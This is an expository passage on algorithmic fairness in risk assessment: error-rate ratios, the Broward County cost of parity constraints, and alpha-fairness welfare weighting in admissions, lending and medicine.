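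Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions calibration, the criterion Hedden does not reject. He points out that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias, and finds it difficult to see why an algorithm should be different. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates, and complains that researchers writing on trade-offs assume, without checking, that both calibration and equal false positive rates measure something morally important.

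#### Hellman on belief and action

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a role for error rates that is compatible with much of this. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equal predictive accuracy is the wrong measure of fairness because it bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does.

Hellman attaches more importance to the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can show how an institution weighs the two errors. If a court wrongly detains many people for each person it wrongly releases in one group, but few in another, it may be treating the first group's liberty as less important. ProPublica's table shows 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants.

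Hellman holds that unequal ratios do not themselves constitute unfairness but give important reasons to suspect it. They do seem to be a reason to investigate, though the suspicion will often be mistaken. In the court example, the single 30% threshold produces about 12 false positives per false negative in group A and three in group B, although the court weighs the errors in the same way for everyone. An investigator who has the risk estimates should therefore calculate what ratios a single threshold would produce before drawing any conclusion. The investigator can often check the threshold directly if software makes the decisions, but not if a human judge decides by intuition.

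Hellman also thinks that more accurate algorithms would reduce the unfairness, and that designers hold back from making them because they wrongly assume the law forbids any use of race.

### The cost in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) measured what is lost by equalising error rates, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants. They trained a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using everything in the data except race. It was slightly more accurate than the COMPAS violence score.

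They assumed that the court detains 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS labeled medium or high risk. For each fairness requirement, they found the thresholds that prevented as much violent crime as possible, then compared the result with that of a single threshold. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, each time setting the thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

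The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Removing such gaps had these effects:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
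| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If release counts as selection, the middle row shows the effect of requiring Cole's equal opportunity. The 7% increase in violent crime is an increase on a fairly small number. The detention rates above and the violent rearrest rates of 21% and 12% imply that, out of 1,000 defendants, the single threshold would release about 63 who are later arrested for violence. Equal false positive rates would add about four more. The court would also jail 42 people it would otherwise have released, and release 42 riskier people in their place.

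Four additional violent offenders per 1,000 defendants would seriously harm their victims. Many courts already accept such harm for other reasons, since any court could prevent more violence by detaining more people. The estimate is uncertain. The study kept everyone arrested for violence within two years but dropped other people who lacked two full years of data, so it probably overstates how often defendants reoffended. Barenstein later criticized the same imbalance in ProPublica's file. The study also counts arrests instead of crimes, though this matters less for violence than for drugs.

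Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues point out that American courts would probably apply their strictest constitutional test to thresholds that differ by race. They also suggest ways to reduce wrongful detention while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect better information, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. Supervision would make each false positive much less harmful, though it would not make the error rates equal.

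### Why the cost varies

When Cole's hypothetical colleges switch from a single threshold to equal opportunity, they lose about one success per 100 places in Case B, but seven in Case C and six in Case D.

A simple product explains the differences. If parity transfers n places from one set of people to another, the expected loss is

n × (p − q),

where p is the average chance of success of the people who lose places and q is that of the people who gain them. The same formula works for a court if we count places in jail and violent reoffenders kept there. The next table puts Cole's cases and Broward County on a common scale, using the approximate conversion above for the county.

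| Setting and requirement | Places transferred, per 100 | Loss, per 100 places | Average difference in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, equal opportunity | 12 | 1.3 | 11 points |
| Case B, equal selection rates | 16 | 2.0 | 13 points |
| Broward County, equal false positive rates | 14 | 1.5 | 10 points |
| Broward County, equal detention rates | 17 | 1.9 | 11 points |
| Case D, equal opportunity | 17 | 6 | 35 points |

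The real court and the invented college in Case B lose about the same amount, although one loss is stated as "7% more violent crime" and the other as "one fewer success per 100 places". Case D transfers about as many places as the others but loses three to five times as much. Its test works poorly for minority applicants, and only 16% of them could succeed, so the college has to admit people whose chances of success are as low as 25% while rejecting majority applicants whose chances are as high as 73%. In Case B, those figures are 50% and 68%.

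The number of successes lost per transferred place therefore depends on how much the last people selected from each group differ in their chance of success. In Case B, a score one standard deviation higher raises the chance of success only from 50% to 72%, so the college can move its two cutoffs well apart without admitting many people who are likely to fail. A test that separates strong and weak applicants more sharply increases the loss from each transfer. But a more accurate test also rejects fewer capable people by mistake, which weakens one reason for transferring places.

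All these comparisons start from the best possible single threshold, so parity can only make the total worse. Real institutions often start from a less efficient rule, and parity can then improve the total. The employer in Emelianov and colleagues' model, for example, ignores the extra noise in one group's scores. Hsu and colleagues also found little loss of performance when they adjusted trained models, but even a small drop in accuracy can matter if the errors result in violent crimes.

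### When parity can leave everyone worse off

In medicine, parity can harm people in both groups without benefiting anyone, whereas in the cases so far one person's loss has been another's gain. The 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, gives the example of diabetes screening, based on a survey of about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. The paper applies a recommendation to screen anyone with at least a 1.5% risk, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans.

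A health service could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients who need the test would then miss it, and some white patients would take time off work for a test they do not need. There are enough tests for everybody, so withholding them from Asian patients would not help white patients. Equal selection rates are hard to defend here, and so are equal false positive rates, which would require the same kind of change.

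Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar claim about Broward County. Suppose society would detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime, so the best threshold for detention is a 25% risk. The best thresholds that equalize false positive rates are then 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these numbers in the opposite order, but the rest of its argument requires this one.) White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% are jailed unnecessarily. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% go free, and since people often commit violence against members of their own community, other black residents bear most of the danger.

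This is weaker than the medical example. A patient who misses a useful test is worse off, but a black defendant who avoids jail is better off, even if a neighbor is less safe. The claim that black residents are worse off overall also assumes that 25% is the right threshold for their community. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a black defendant might harm society more than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds.

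College admissions are different again, because people disagree about the goal. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues consider colleges that want both well-prepared students and a diverse class but may weigh these aims differently. They prove that several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that all these colleges would give up for the same alternative.

Case D with the groups reversed shows how this can happen. The minority then has the higher base rate, and under equal opportunity the college admits majority applicants with a 24% chance of success and rejects minority applicants with chances of almost 70%. With a single threshold, the college would have more minority students and more successes. In the original Case B, however, the college cannot increase either number above its level under equal opportunity without reducing the other. The general theorem is therefore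 a good reason to check the results of a parity rule, but not to expect every such rule to be wasteful.

They also prove that, for almost every pair of risk distributions, the best policy violates both equal selection rates and equal false positive rates. But a policy violates these criteria even if the rates differ by a hundredth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore shows that exact parity nearly always requires a worse policy, but we need the estimates from Broward County and Cole's cases to judge how much worse.

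### Counting what applicants gain

These estimates count successes, crimes or correct decisions, but leave out how much a place is worth to the person who gets it, which may vary greatly. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, start from the welfare of all applicants, including those rejected, and ask whether a concern for fair distribution would lead to parity.

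They add up everyone's welfare with a formula that economists and engineers call alpha fairness. If person i has welfare uᵢ, the total is

Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

or the sum of the logarithms of uᵢ when α equals 1. At α = 0, only the total amount of welfare matters. As α increases, gains to badly off people count for more, and at very high values the formula considers almost nothing but the position of the worst off.

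Suppose a college has one place left. Clara has a welfare of 4 and would gain 2 from admission, while Daniel has a welfare of 1 and would gain 1. At α = 0, the college should admit Clara because she would gain more. At α = 1, it should compare log(6/4) = .41 for Clara with log(2/1) = .69 for Daniel, and admit Daniel. The choice switches from Clara to Daniel when α is a little under .6.

Chen and colleagues apply this to an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. As α increases, the best policy selects more of the disadvantaged group, but it selects both groups at equal rates only at one particular value of α. Below that value it selects a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged group, and above it a larger share. If α is high enough and there are enough places, it may select everyone in the disadvantaged group. The formula can also produce equal opportunity under some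 conditions, but Chen and colleagues find predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, of limited use.

The result changes when selection can hurt people. In one of their scenarios, mortgage borrowers who cannot repay may face eviction, and a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan. However high α is, the best policy never lends to more than the other two thirds, even if this leaves the groups with unequal selection rates.

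This approach gives a better reason for departing from a single threshold than wanting two percentages to match. Daniel gets the place because he has less and needs it more. But that reason depends on his own circumstances, so a poor applicant from the advantaged group would have the same claim, and a rich applicant from the disadvantaged group would not. The college would also have to estimate how much each applicant stands to gain, which is probably harder than predicting grades. The formula includes only the applicants, so a medical school would have to add the welfare of future patients, and a court that of future victims, before using it to choose a threshold.
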